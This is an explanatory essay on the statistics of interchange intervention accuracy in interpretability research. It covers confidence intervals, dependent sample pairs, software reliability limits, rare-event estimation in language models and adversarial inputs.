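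If a network that returns sums as decimals is never more than 0.4 away from the high-level model's total, rounding its output always gives the right answer. An average error of 0.4 does not guarantee this, because the network could be exactly right 49 times out of 50 and off by 20 the other time.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the average difference between two models' outputs matches no individual case. One model adds two whole numbers and rounds the sum down to a multiple of 10, and the other rounds each number down before adding. Their outputs differ by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and are otherwise equal. If all last digits are equally likely, the difference is 10 in 45 percent of cases and 0 in the other 55 percent, so the average is 4.5.

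When outputs can only match or differ, a single failure gives the largest possible worst-case error, so the "and" network with six failures scores the same as one that fails every time. Beckers and colleagues also offer a compromise, which averages over circumstances but still takes the worst intervention. For the "and" network, this means fixing the value we copy in and averaging over the four base inputs. The worst value is the H₁ of 0.45 from (True, False), because copying it in causes failures on two of the four base inputs. The failure rate is 18.75 percent on average, 50 percent for the worst copied value and 100 percent for the worst pair.

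They had good reasons for not always using the worst case. The point of a simple description is often to leave out very unlikely cases. We can describe a room as being at 70°F without worrying about a heater that leaves one corner scorching and the rest freezing, with an average of 70°F. For such cases, one of their definitions averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention, weighted by likelihood.

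In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) replace the maximum with an average over all interventions. They want substitutes that take less computation than simulations of every individual in, say, an epidemic. A policymaker using one cares more about some interventions than others, perhaps because some cost too much to carry out, and can weight the average accordingly. This works because the policymaker decides which policies to consider, but a language model's developer can't decide which inputs people will give it.

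## How precisely a sample fixes the accuracy

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 pairs of inputs from a chosen distribution and finds that the network and the high-level model disagree on 10. The IIA in this sample is 99 percent. Another 1,000 pairs from the same distribution would probably give a slightly different figure, so the researcher needs a range that is likely to contain the IIA for the whole distribution.

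### The exact interval

If the researcher draws every pair independently, each has the same probability ε of being a failure. The number of failures in n pairs then follows the binomial distribution:

probability of exactly k failures = C(n, k) × ε^k × (1 − ε)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of n. We know n and k, and we want to know which values of ε are plausible. The exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, rules out the values that would make the observed count surprising:

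- The upper limit is the ε at which 10 or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5 percent. For 1,000 pairs, this is 1.83 percent.
- The lower limit is the ε at which 10 or more failures would have a probability of only 2.5 percent. This is 0.48 percent.

The 95 percent interval for the failure rate therefore runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent, and the interval for the IIA from 98.2 to 99.5 percent.

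The upper limit falls below the true failure rate only when a sample contains unusually few failures, which occurs in at most 2.5 percent of samples. The lower limit falls above the true rate in at most another 2.5 percent. So whatever the true rate is, at least 95 percent of samples give an interval that contains it.

A common shortcut is to take the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here this gives 0.4 to 1.6 percent, which isn't far off. But when there are no failures, the interval has zero width, so a perfect score on just 20 pairs would seem to prove that the two models always agree.

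### What a perfect score shows

With no failures there is no lower limit to find, so we can put the whole 5 percent on the upper side. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − ε)^n, and the upper limit is the ε that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − ε)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − ε) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε, so ε ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. With no failures in 300 pairs, the upper limit is about 1 percent, and with none in 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent.

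A perfect score on 300 pairs is compatible with a true IIA of 99 percent, which is an error rate of 1 percent. Reducing that possible error rate tenfold takes ten times as many pairs. When a researcher can test every pair, as with the adding network, they can calculate the IIA exactly.

### Scores from 200 pairs

Published scores often come from smaller samples. A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to produce a given behaviour, and circuits in language models can have hundreds of connections. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) removes the least important connections in stages and trains a small add-on to the network to keep its outputs close to the original ones.

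One test case is completing a sentence with the right name, such as "Juana", in the language model GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had assigned roles in this task to 26 of the network's attention heads, which move information between words. Senthil Kumar takes the high-level model and the alignment from that work and intervenes at two stages, on the heads that write the answer and on the heads that feed them. The comparison includes the condensed circuit, a frozen circuit that performs the task equally well without retraining, and the unmodified network.

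The three training runs, called seeds, had 200 prompt pairs each. Each reported score is the median of the three, so it comes from one run on 200 pairs. We added the exact 95 percent intervals.

| Network | IIA, answer stage | Interval | IIA, earlier stage | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed circuit | 99.5% | 97.2–99.99% | 93.0% | 88.5–96.1% |
| Frozen circuit | 98.5% | 95.7–99.7% | 73.5% | 66.8–79.5% |
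| Unmodified network | 99.5% | 97.2–99.99% | 64.5% | 57.4–71.1% |

A score of 99.5 percent means one failure in a sample of 200 pairs. The true failure rate could be as high as one in 36 or as low as one in 7,900, so the half percent is only a rough estimate. The differences between the three networks at the answer stage could also be due to sampling error. At the earlier stage, the condensed circuit's lead is far too large for sampling error to explain.

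The three seeds do not amount to a single sample of 600, because each seed produces a different retrained network and the seeds share a dataset. The unmodified network scored between 64 and 65 percent every time. By our calculation, three independent samples of 200 would give scores that close together only about 4 percent of the time, so the seeds probably have many test pairs in common. Testing the same 200 pairs three times doesn't narrow the interval the way adding 400 new pairs would.

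Senthil Kumar is careful about this problem in the study's main result, which compares the sizes of condensed and frozen circuits in 96 runs, with three seeds for each of 32 combinations of task and model. The study counts each combination once, and the condensed circuits were smaller in 30 of the 32. A split this uneven would happen about once in four million times if each comparison were a coin toss. Senthil Kumar notes that treating all 96 runs as independent would have reduced this probability to about 10^−29.

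### A million pairs from two thousand inputs

The same problem can be much worse for interchange interventions, because a researcher can pair every base input with every source input. With 1,000 of each, this gives a million pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used this design in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* to measure how far a circuit's output departs from the full network's. Because the million pairs are not independent, they count them as only 1,000 samples when estimating the precision of the high percentiles of that difference.

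Suppose success depends only on the base input, and 10 of the 1,000 bases fail with every source. The researcher observes 10,000 failures in a million pairs, but has learned only that 10 of 1,000 bases fail. The correct interval for the failure rate is therefore still 0.5 to 1.8 percent. This is about 35 times as wide as the interval of 0.98 to 1.02 percent that the binomial formula would give for a million pairs.

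Usually some of the variation comes from the base, some from the source and some from the particular combination. If these shares are a, b and c, which add up to 1, a sample with m bases and n sources is worth as much as

1 / (a/m + b/n + c/(mn))

independent pairs. Even if the base and the source each account for only 5 percent of the variation, a million crossed pairs are worth about 9,900 independent ones. The value can't fall below 1,000, since that is what the formula gives when c is 0. Counting the pairs as 1,000 samples is therefore cautious but safe.

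A researcher can often get a narrower interval by resampling whole inputs. They draw 1,000 bases at random with replacement from the 1,000 they have, do the same with the sources, and recalculate the IIA over all combinations. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results serves as an approximate interval. Resampling individual pairs would be wrong, because it would again treat them as independent.

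Resampling doesn't help when every pair succeeds, because each repetition gives 100 percent. Instead, we can match each base with a different source to get 1,000 independent pairs from the million. None of them failed, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate. Applying the rule to the full million would give 0.0003 percent, which is unjustified because if 0.2 percent of bases failed with every source, a sample of 1,000 bases would still miss all of them about 13 percent of the time.

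Prompts can also depend on each other through their wording, because researchers often generate them from templates, which are sentences with blanks for names and objects. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them, so a high-level model that fits one template may well fail on another.

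Whether this widens the interval depends on which templates the claim covers. If the sampling distribution contains exactly ten templates and the sample includes them all, the choice of templates adds no uncertainty. But if the researcher drew the ten at random from a larger pool, the sample contains only ten independent observations of templates, however many prompts the researcher generates from each. Even if the high-level model fits all ten perfectly, the upper limit for the share of templates in the pool on which it fails is 26 percent.

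### Choosing the winner on the test pairs

So far we have assumed that the researcher decided what to test before seeing the results. In practice, they may try many layers, subspaces and high-level models and report the combination with the highest IIA. That score is biased upward because the combination may have ranked first partly by luck in the sample.

Suppose there are 100 candidates, each with a true failure rate of 1.5 percent. Each has only about a 1.1 percent chance of passing all 300 test pairs, but if their scores vary independently, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will. The researcher would then report a perfect score, and the rule of three would wrongly put that candidate's failure rate below 1 percent. Candidates tested on the same pairs tend to succeed and fail together, which weakens this effect but rarely removes it.

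One remedy is to correct for the number of candidates. To keep the total risk of error at 5 percent, the researcher allows each of the 100 candidates a risk of only 0.05 percent. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 7.6, and the upper limit after 300 successes rises from 1 percent to 2.5 percent. Bringing it back to 1 percent takes about 760 successes. This is a fairly small increase for 100 candidates, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of their number.

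The correction works only if the researcher counts every candidate, including those they abandoned. It also doesn't apply directly to a learned rotation, which is chosen from an infinite set. It is simpler to choose the candidate on one set of pairs and measure its IIA on another. Since the new pairs weren't used to choose the candidate, the exact interval is valid no matter how many candidates there were.

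Senthil Kumar uses separate sets for training, validation and testing. The procedure uses the 2,000 validation examples a median of 32 times per run to decide which connections to remove, and the 1,000 test examples once at the end. All 96 selected circuits came within five percentage points of the full network's accuracy on the validation examples. On the test examples, 91 did, and the other five missed that margin by a median of 0.9 points. Selecting circuits on the validation examples therefore introduced little bias here, but the test set was needed to show that. The interchange interventions also use examples from the test set.

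A held-out score measures the accuracy of one chosen circuit, not whether the same procedure would choose that circuit again. Earlier researchers found that a leading method of circuit discovery can select a substantially different circuit when given new data from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues propose a more stable method, but even with a stable method, the accuracy of a circuit and the repeatability of the choice are separate results.

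### Testing software for a billion hours

Engineers who certify aircraft software reached the limits of this kind of evidence decades ago. The requirement they quote most often is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that, at that rate, a single system would still have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many systems, so the total risk is higher.

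The rule of three asks for 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different route. They start with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the software a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of perfect operation thus give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of surviving a billion hours take a billion hours of testing. An observer with more confidence at the outset needs less testing, but then most of the assurance comes from the prior opinion. For instance, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of surviving a million must essentially have believed in those odds already.

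Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years. Distinguishing this system from one ten times worse, with only a small chance of error, takes three failures and 342 years.

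They also examined ways around the problem. One is for testers to repair each fault they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program, the rate dropped from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent of inputs over six recorded stages. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

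Another idea is to run several independently written versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will very rarely fail together. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Difficult base inputs similarly make crossed pairs fail together.

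Faster testing is more promising. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input per day in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because real-time systems such as flight controls receive many inputs per second. Interpretability researchers can often test faster than a network is used, since they can run swaps in large batches without waiting for users. Three million independent pairs without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million, but that limit still allows a thousand failures in a billion inputs.

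In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintain that the basic message of their 1993 paper is still valid, though cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. They argue that with enough tests, the main doubt shifts from the sample size to the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is correct. In an interchange intervention, the high-level model supplies the correct answer, so the oracle is easy to provide. But a mistake in the code that performs the swaps could still affect every pair, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal it.

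Littlewood and Strigini also reject two lessons that others drew from their work. The first is that there is a fixed limit on what anyone can establish about software, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They reply that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that a single limit for everything from a few lines of code to air traffic control would be absurd. The second is that, because no one can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, systems can be certified without that demonstration. They think a risk assessment should reveal limited grounds for confidence before anyone deploys the system.

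If they rewrote the paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on how confident anyone can be in a claim about software, since no such claim is certain. They also want engineers to distinguish evidence of a low failure rate from evidence for the "probability of perfection", their term for the chance that the software has no faults. Proofs and good engineering practice are mainly evidence for perfection. If we are 99 percent sure that a proof is sound and its assumptions hold, we can be 99 percent sure that the failures it rules out will never happen, however long the system runs. If tests make us 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below one in a million, we should still be prepared for up to about ten failures in ten million uses.

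## What the average leaves open about rare inputs

Even if we knew from an unlimited sample that the IIA was exactly 99 percent, we would know only that 1 percent of all interventions fail. A hospital might want to use the high-level model to predict how the network handles questions about newborns. It would need the failure rate for those questions in particular, and they could be a tiny part of the sampling distribution.

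### The worst a group can do

Take any group of interventions and call its probability under the sampling distribution m. The failures inside the group are some of the failures overall, so their total probability can't exceed ε. Dividing by m gives

failure rate within the group ≤ ε / m

| Group's share of interventions | Highest possible failure rate at 99% IIA | At 95% IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
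| 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% |

Once m is at or below ε, the bound is useless, because every intervention in the group could fail. We can't improve the bound from the average alone, since all the failures may be in one group. They were in the tiny network for logical "and" with an IIA of 81.25 percent. The high-level model predicts True in a quarter of the interventions, so the bound on the failure rate for that group is 18.75 / 25 = 75 percent. The network reaches this bound, failing in six of the group's eight interventions.

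The bound holds for every group at once, including groups nobody has thought of. If the researcher can name a small group, it is better to draw interventions from that group alone and estimate its failure rate directly, as the hospital could do for newborns.

### How many inputs can fail

Each intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source, so the number of bad inputs consistent with a given IIA depends on how the bad inputs cause failures. In the table, q is the share of inputs in the bad group, and we draw the base and the source independently from the same large set.

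| Which pairs fail | Equation | q at 99% IIA | q at 95% IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a bad base or a bad source | 1 − (1 − q)² = ε | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Those with a bad base | q = ε | 1% | 5% |
| Those with a bad base and a bad source | q² = ε | 10% | 22% |

The first row would apply if the network stored the variable in an unusual place for some inputs. The intervention would copy the wrong value when one of these inputs was the source, and the copied value would have no effect when one was the base. At 99 percent interchange intervention accuracy, one input in 200 could fail this way with every input it is paired with.

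The last row would apply if the network confused rare names with each other but never with common ones. A tenth of all inputs could then contain a rare name even if 99 percent of interventions succeeded. At 95 percent, more than a fifth could. A researcher who tested each rare name only against common ones would find no failures.

### Rare in testing, common in use

If a class of failures has probability p, a sample of n independent interventions misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. If the class occurs once in 10,000 interventions, a sample of 1,000 misses it about 90 percent of the time. A researcher needs about 30,000 interventions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

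The same formula applies to use after testing. If people rely on the high-level model a million times, and their cases come from the sampling distribution, they will run into that class about 100 times. With a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent uses is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

and in 300 uses it is 95 percent. This matters for any argument that combines many predictions from the high-level model and needs all of them to be right.

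Real uses are often not independent. A failure rate of 1 percent could mean that one user in a hundred submits only inputs that fail, while the others never submit any.

### Mapping which inputs agree

Researchers can learn more from the same interventions if they record which pairs failed. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this record into an interchangeability graph. Each input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every high-level variable. If every two inputs in a set are joined, the set is called a clique, and the high-level model is an exact abstraction for swaps within it.

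Finding the largest clique in a big graph is very hard, and a few stray failures can break up an otherwise consistent set. Li and colleagues therefore look for sets, which they call buckets, in which at least 98 percent of pairs are consistent. They also leave out inputs that the network gets wrong.

Their simplest test is a logic task on six symbols. The correct answer is "A or B", where

- A is true if the third symbol differs from the fifth and the first differs from the sixth.
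- B is true if the second symbol equals the fourth.

They trained GPT-2 small on this task until it was right 99.7 percent of the time. They deliberately started with an overly simple high-level model with a single variable for the final answer. Distributed alignment search found a location in the network where this variable had an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into two buckets, one with A false and the other with A true. Swaps within each bucket nearly always succeeded, but swaps between them often failed.

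We can reproduce this pattern by assuming that the location stores B and nothing else:

| A in the base | A in the source | Network's answer after the swap | High-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | B from the source | B from the source |
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | B from the source |
| False | True | B from the source | True |

The first two rows always agree, and the last two disagree whenever B is false in the source. If each of the two conditions in A holds half the time, A is true for a quarter of inputs. Then 37.5 percent of pairs combine an input where A is true with one where A is false. Half of those pairs fail, so the IIA is about 0.81, close to the 0.78 that the researchers measured.

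If A were true for only 1 percent of inputs, the same calculation would give an IIA of 99 percent. The high-level model would be just as wrong as before, since it would still use B alone as the answer. On base inputs where A is true, about half of all swaps would fail. A hypothesis can therefore score 99 percent while leaving out an entire variable, if that variable rarely matters.

In the actual experiment, the split showed that the high-level model was missing A. Li and colleagues added it, repeated the procedure at an earlier location, and found one of the two conditions that make up A. This is a favourable case because they knew the right formula from the start.

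They also tried the method on pretrained language models. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answered a question about one of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer." According to the high-level model, the network finds the position of the right statement and looks up the answer there. Only 24 percent of pairs were consistent. The high-level model worked well when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last one, and poorly for the six in between. A classifier that used only the position could pick out new inputs on which IIA was 90 percent. One that used features of the network's internal state reached 98 percent, so something other than position also matters.

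But a high score inside a bucket can be trivial. One test on Llama-3.1-8B used the language spoken in a given city as the variable. IIA was only 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent for pairs of English-speaking cities and for pairs of Spanish-speaking cities. In such pairs, the predicted answer is the same before and after the swap, so a swap that did nothing would also succeed. The same is true of the logic inputs with A true, where the answer is always True. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned location separates a few large groups of cities and doesn't represent language in general.

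The 98 percent threshold is also too loose for alignments that score well. If 99 percent of all pairs are consistent, the whole set of inputs already qualifies as one bucket, so the method does not divide it further. In a bucket at 98 percent, about 1 percent of the inputs could fail with every partner. To find these rare failures, a researcher would have to raise the threshold or examine the few inconsistent pairs directly.

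### How large a consistent set must be

A high average might at least guarantee that some large set of inputs is free of failures. Turán's theorem, a classic result about graphs, lets us work out how large. It states that if a graph with N points has no clique of more than r points, it has at most

(1 − 1/r) × N²/2

lines. For large N, there are about N²/2 pairs in total. If a share δ of them is inconsistent, the interchangeability graph has about (1 − δ) × N²/2 lines. Therefore

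1 − δ ≤ 1 − 1/r, and so r ≥ 1/δ

If 99 percent of pairs are consistent, the largest fully consistent set must have at least about 100 inputs, and if 95 percent are, at least 20. These minimums don't grow with the domain, so with a million inputs, 99 percent consistency guarantees a set of only about one in 10,000.

The guarantee is even weaker for IIA itself, because a line joins two inputs only if the intervention succeeds in both directions. An IIA of 99 percent means between 98 and 99 percent of pairs are joined, so it guarantees only about 50 inputs. An IIA of 95 percent guarantees about 10.

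The worst case can happen when a million inputs fall into 100 groups of 10,000, and a pair fails only if both inputs are in the same group. About 1 percent of pairs fail, but a consistent set can contain only one input from each group, so it has at most 100 inputs.

This would be a strange network, since inputs would agree only with inputs unlike themselves. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, similar inputs tended to agree. If the failures instead came from 0.5 percent of inputs that fail with every partner, removing those would leave a consistent set of about 995,000. If each pair failed at random with a probability of 1 percent, we estimate that the largest consistent set would have roughly 1,500 inputs. All three networks would have the same share of consistent pairs, so a researcher could not tell them apart from that share alone.

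### The worst inputs for three circuits

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined the tails of the distribution for three published circuits. The first completes sentences with the right name, like the sentence about Juana and Kristi. The second finds the next undescribed parameter in the documentation of a Python function. The third completes the second year in phrases such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" so that it is later than the first.

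If a circuit performs all the computation for its task, changing the rest of the network shouldn't affect the output on that task. Researchers tested this by running the network on one input and replacing the contributions of everything outside the circuit with those from a second input, which is a kind of interchange intervention. They measured the change in the output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

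The tests covered a million input pairs per circuit, first pairing any two inputs and then pairing only matched inputs, as in the original studies of these circuits. For the name task, matched inputs mention the same place and object.

| Circuit | Mean, any pair | 99.9th percentile | Maximum | Mean, matched pairs | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
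| Documentation | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Matching reduces the average divergence much more than the worst case. For the name circuit, the mean falls to about a ninth of its unmatched value, while the maximum falls by only 40 percent. The worst matched pair has 15 times the mean divergence. In another matched pair, with a divergence of 7.07, Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full network correctly continues with "Stephen", but the circuit continues with "Jacob".

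With unrestricted pairs, the name circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't identify them. The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball, and a single sentence about Erica and Justin accounts for four of the ten. A comparison across the whole sample supports the pattern better, although the circuit also did poorly with some other objects and places.

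The dataset has only eight objects, so kisses and necklaces are common in it. In ordinary text they would be much rarer and would affect an average less. The researchers also suspect that the circuit could do very badly on objects other than those eight.

Seven of the documentation circuit's ten worst pairs share the same second input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even when the first function had no such parameter. The year circuit performed best. In its ten worst unrestricted pairs, its most likely answer always matched the full network's, so a measure that counts only matching answers would have recorded no failures for those pairs.

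uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many independent samples it takes to put an upper limit on a high percentile. They use a slightly higher percentile of the sample as the limit:

| Percentile to limit | Sample percentile used | Confidence | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 99th | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 96th | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 99.95th | 99.9% | 31,236 |

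The first row is easy to check. The 99th percentile of 59 values is the largest of them, and the chance that all 59 fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. This method works for any divergence measure because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. But it can't bound the maximum, because however many samples we take, a rarer case could be worse.

### Making rare failures common

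Ordinary sampling is impractical for estimating a probability of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested alternatives on networks with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a network would rank a particular token highest, using tokens for which that probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the network only 65,536 times. To check the estimates, they ran the network on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

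One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose swaps fail only if the base contains a certain word, which appears in one base out of a million. We could draw bases so that half of them contain the word. Half the swaps would then fail, but we would count each failure as only

(1/1,000,000) / (1/2) = 2/1,000,000

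of a failure, because the new distribution makes such bases 500,000 times as common. The estimate is ½ × 2/1,000,000, which is the correct one in a million.

We had to know about the word, though. Wu and Hilton find tokens that make the event more likely by using the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output. If their search misses an important kind of input, the estimate will usually be too low, and it will be zero if the search finds no examples at all. In this respect, importance sampling is as hard as deliberately searching for failures.

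Their other approach doesn't need an example of the event. It splits the network's last internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 observed states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the token.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton still see a need for the second approach. If a network computed a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen code, but it would be easy to estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random.

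The assumption of independence can fail badly in the tails, because two uncorrelated quantities can still tend to reach extreme values together. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same networks and found that the second approach usually overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Importance sampling often returned zero for those tokens, which is the more dangerous error for someone worried about safety.

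Their own method replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. For example, if an event has a probability of one in a million, we can reach it in six stages that each have a probability of one in ten:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

The method starts with many internal states and scores each by how close the chosen token is to being ranked highest. It discards states that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and changes the copies slightly while keeping their scores above the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the token ranks first. Multiplying the shares of states that survive each stage estimates the probability of that outcome.

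The new method's estimates were less biased than those of the older method, which was based on independence, but their errors varied more from token to token. The new method did better or about equally well when overestimates and underestimates counted the same, and the older method did better when underestimates counted for much more. The reference values are also uncertain for events this rare. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48 percent.

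Parulekar and Liu warn that their method does not certify safety. It assumes a particular distribution of internal states, and it may find states that no actual text produces. Both studies chose every token of the input independently, so the results may not carry over to normal sentences.

Neither study estimated how often interchange interventions fail. In principle their methods could, since whether two models disagree after a swap is also a yes-or-no question about randomly drawn inputs. A researcher would have to specify the distribution of input pairs exactly and adapt the methods to a predicted answer that changes from pair to pair.

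### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small evaluation to predict behavior in a much larger deployment. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a question that gets a harmless answer on one try might get a harmful one on another. The researchers therefore measure the probability of a harmful answer to each question and track how the highest probability grows with the number of questions.

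They found that the logarithm of this probability often follows a power law, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a million (10^−6) chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a chance of 10^−2.67, or about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about one in 60. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation.

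The test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 questions were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test's settings, 72 percent were. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions were too low 72 percent of the time.

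The largest deployments they simulated were 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. They expect the trend to continue beyond that size but couldn't check it. They also assume that the questions asked in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation. Because the fit uses only ten values, a different sample can change the forecast considerably.

A similar forecast for interchange interventions would need more than a count of matches. The researcher could record how much probability the network gives to answers other than the predicted one after each swap. A swap where those answers get 45 percent counts as a success in the IIA, just like one where they get 0.01 percent, but it came much closer to failing. If the highest of these values rises steadily as the sample grows, that suggests a larger sample would include failures.

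But this works only if the rare failures are more extreme versions of something visible in the sample. The counter with the stray line steps correctly from every state but one, including the states next to the faulty one, so there are no near misses to extrapolate from.

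## What the average leaves open about adversarial inputs

So far we have assumed that inputs arrive at random. An attacker instead chooses the input after the developer has fixed the network, and can try many inputs before using one. Whether any failure exists and how hard it is to find then matter much more than its probability under the sampling distribution.

The average puts an upper limit on how hard it is to find a failure. An attacker who can draw cases from the sampling distribution and compare the two models' outputs will find one after about 1/ε tries, where ε is the failure rate. That is 100 tries at 99 percent accuracy and 20 at 95 percent. An attacker with their own copy of the network may be able to run even a million tries, and may need only one failure.

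The failure rate sets no matching lower limit on the effort needed to find a failure. A search guided by the network's gradients may take a few hundred steps to reach a failure that random sampling would find once in a billion tries. Other failures may be practically impossible to find, such as one triggered only by an input that produces a chosen cryptographic code. Two networks with the same failure rate can therefore differ enormously in how easy they are to attack.

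### Where an attacker can search

An attacker might search all ordinary inputs, small changes to one particular input, or base-source pairs and internal values.

Anyone who uses a language model can search ordinary inputs by typing whatever they like, and even perfect agreement between the network and the high-level model may not cover what they type. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama does addition, defines causal abstraction as agreement on every pair in a given dataset. A network could meet this definition and still depart from the high-level model on any text outside the dataset.

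Small changes matter when the attacker has to keep the input mostly as it is. A loan applicant can't invent a new income, but can ask to borrow a few cents more. Someone trying to fool an image classifier can change each pixel by an amount too small to notice. If the network gets the original right and the changed version wrong, the changed version is called an adversarial example.

Searching base-source pairs requires access to the network's internal state, which most users don't have. The tiny network for logical "and" answers all four ordinary inputs correctly, so nobody can get a wrong answer out of it by choosing inputs. A researcher who searches its 32 swaps will quickly find one of the six failures. These failures are evidence against the explanation, but they don't give a user a way to cause harm.

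### Changing internal values directly

If the attacker can also change internal values freely, almost any explanation may fail. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) considers an adversary that chooses which internal components to remove, and argues that requiring complete robustness to it is probably too strict. In some theoretical models, a network contains more circuits than neurons and uses only a few of them on any one input. The inactive circuits each add a little noise, which mostly cancels out.

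Suppose there are 10,000 inactive circuits and each adds either 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Their total typically has a magnitude of about 0.1. If an adversary removes every circuit with a negative contribution, the roughly 5,000 that remain add up to about 5, which is 50 times as large. Removing a carefully chosen half of the circuits therefore changes the output, even if the explanation is correct that none of them matters on this input.

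The paper points out that someone editing the network would be unlikely to choose this combination of removals by accident. If they did, the edited network would fail mainly on the one input the combination was tuned for. A set of removals that does damage on many inputs would be more serious. The paper compares the search for such a set to attacks that optimise a single perturbation across many inputs.

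Some changes also put the network into a state that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses changes along "dormant" directions, in which the network's activity doesn't vary across inputs. A failure in such a state may not be evidence of what the network does when people use it. A researcher should therefore check whether any input leads to a similar state before treating an internal attack as a threat.

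*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) fits the map between a detailed and a high-level causal model against an adversary that chooses the worst-case perturbation of the models' random noise, within a limited distance of the noise's original distribution. The perturbations can also represent errors in the researcher's estimate of how the variables affect each other. Robustness to this adversary is a stronger result than a good average, but it doesn't cover every individual input.

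### Errors close to almost every input

When inputs have many dimensions, almost every input can be close to one that fails, even if only 1 percent of inputs fail. An attacker limited to small changes may therefore still be able to cause errors.

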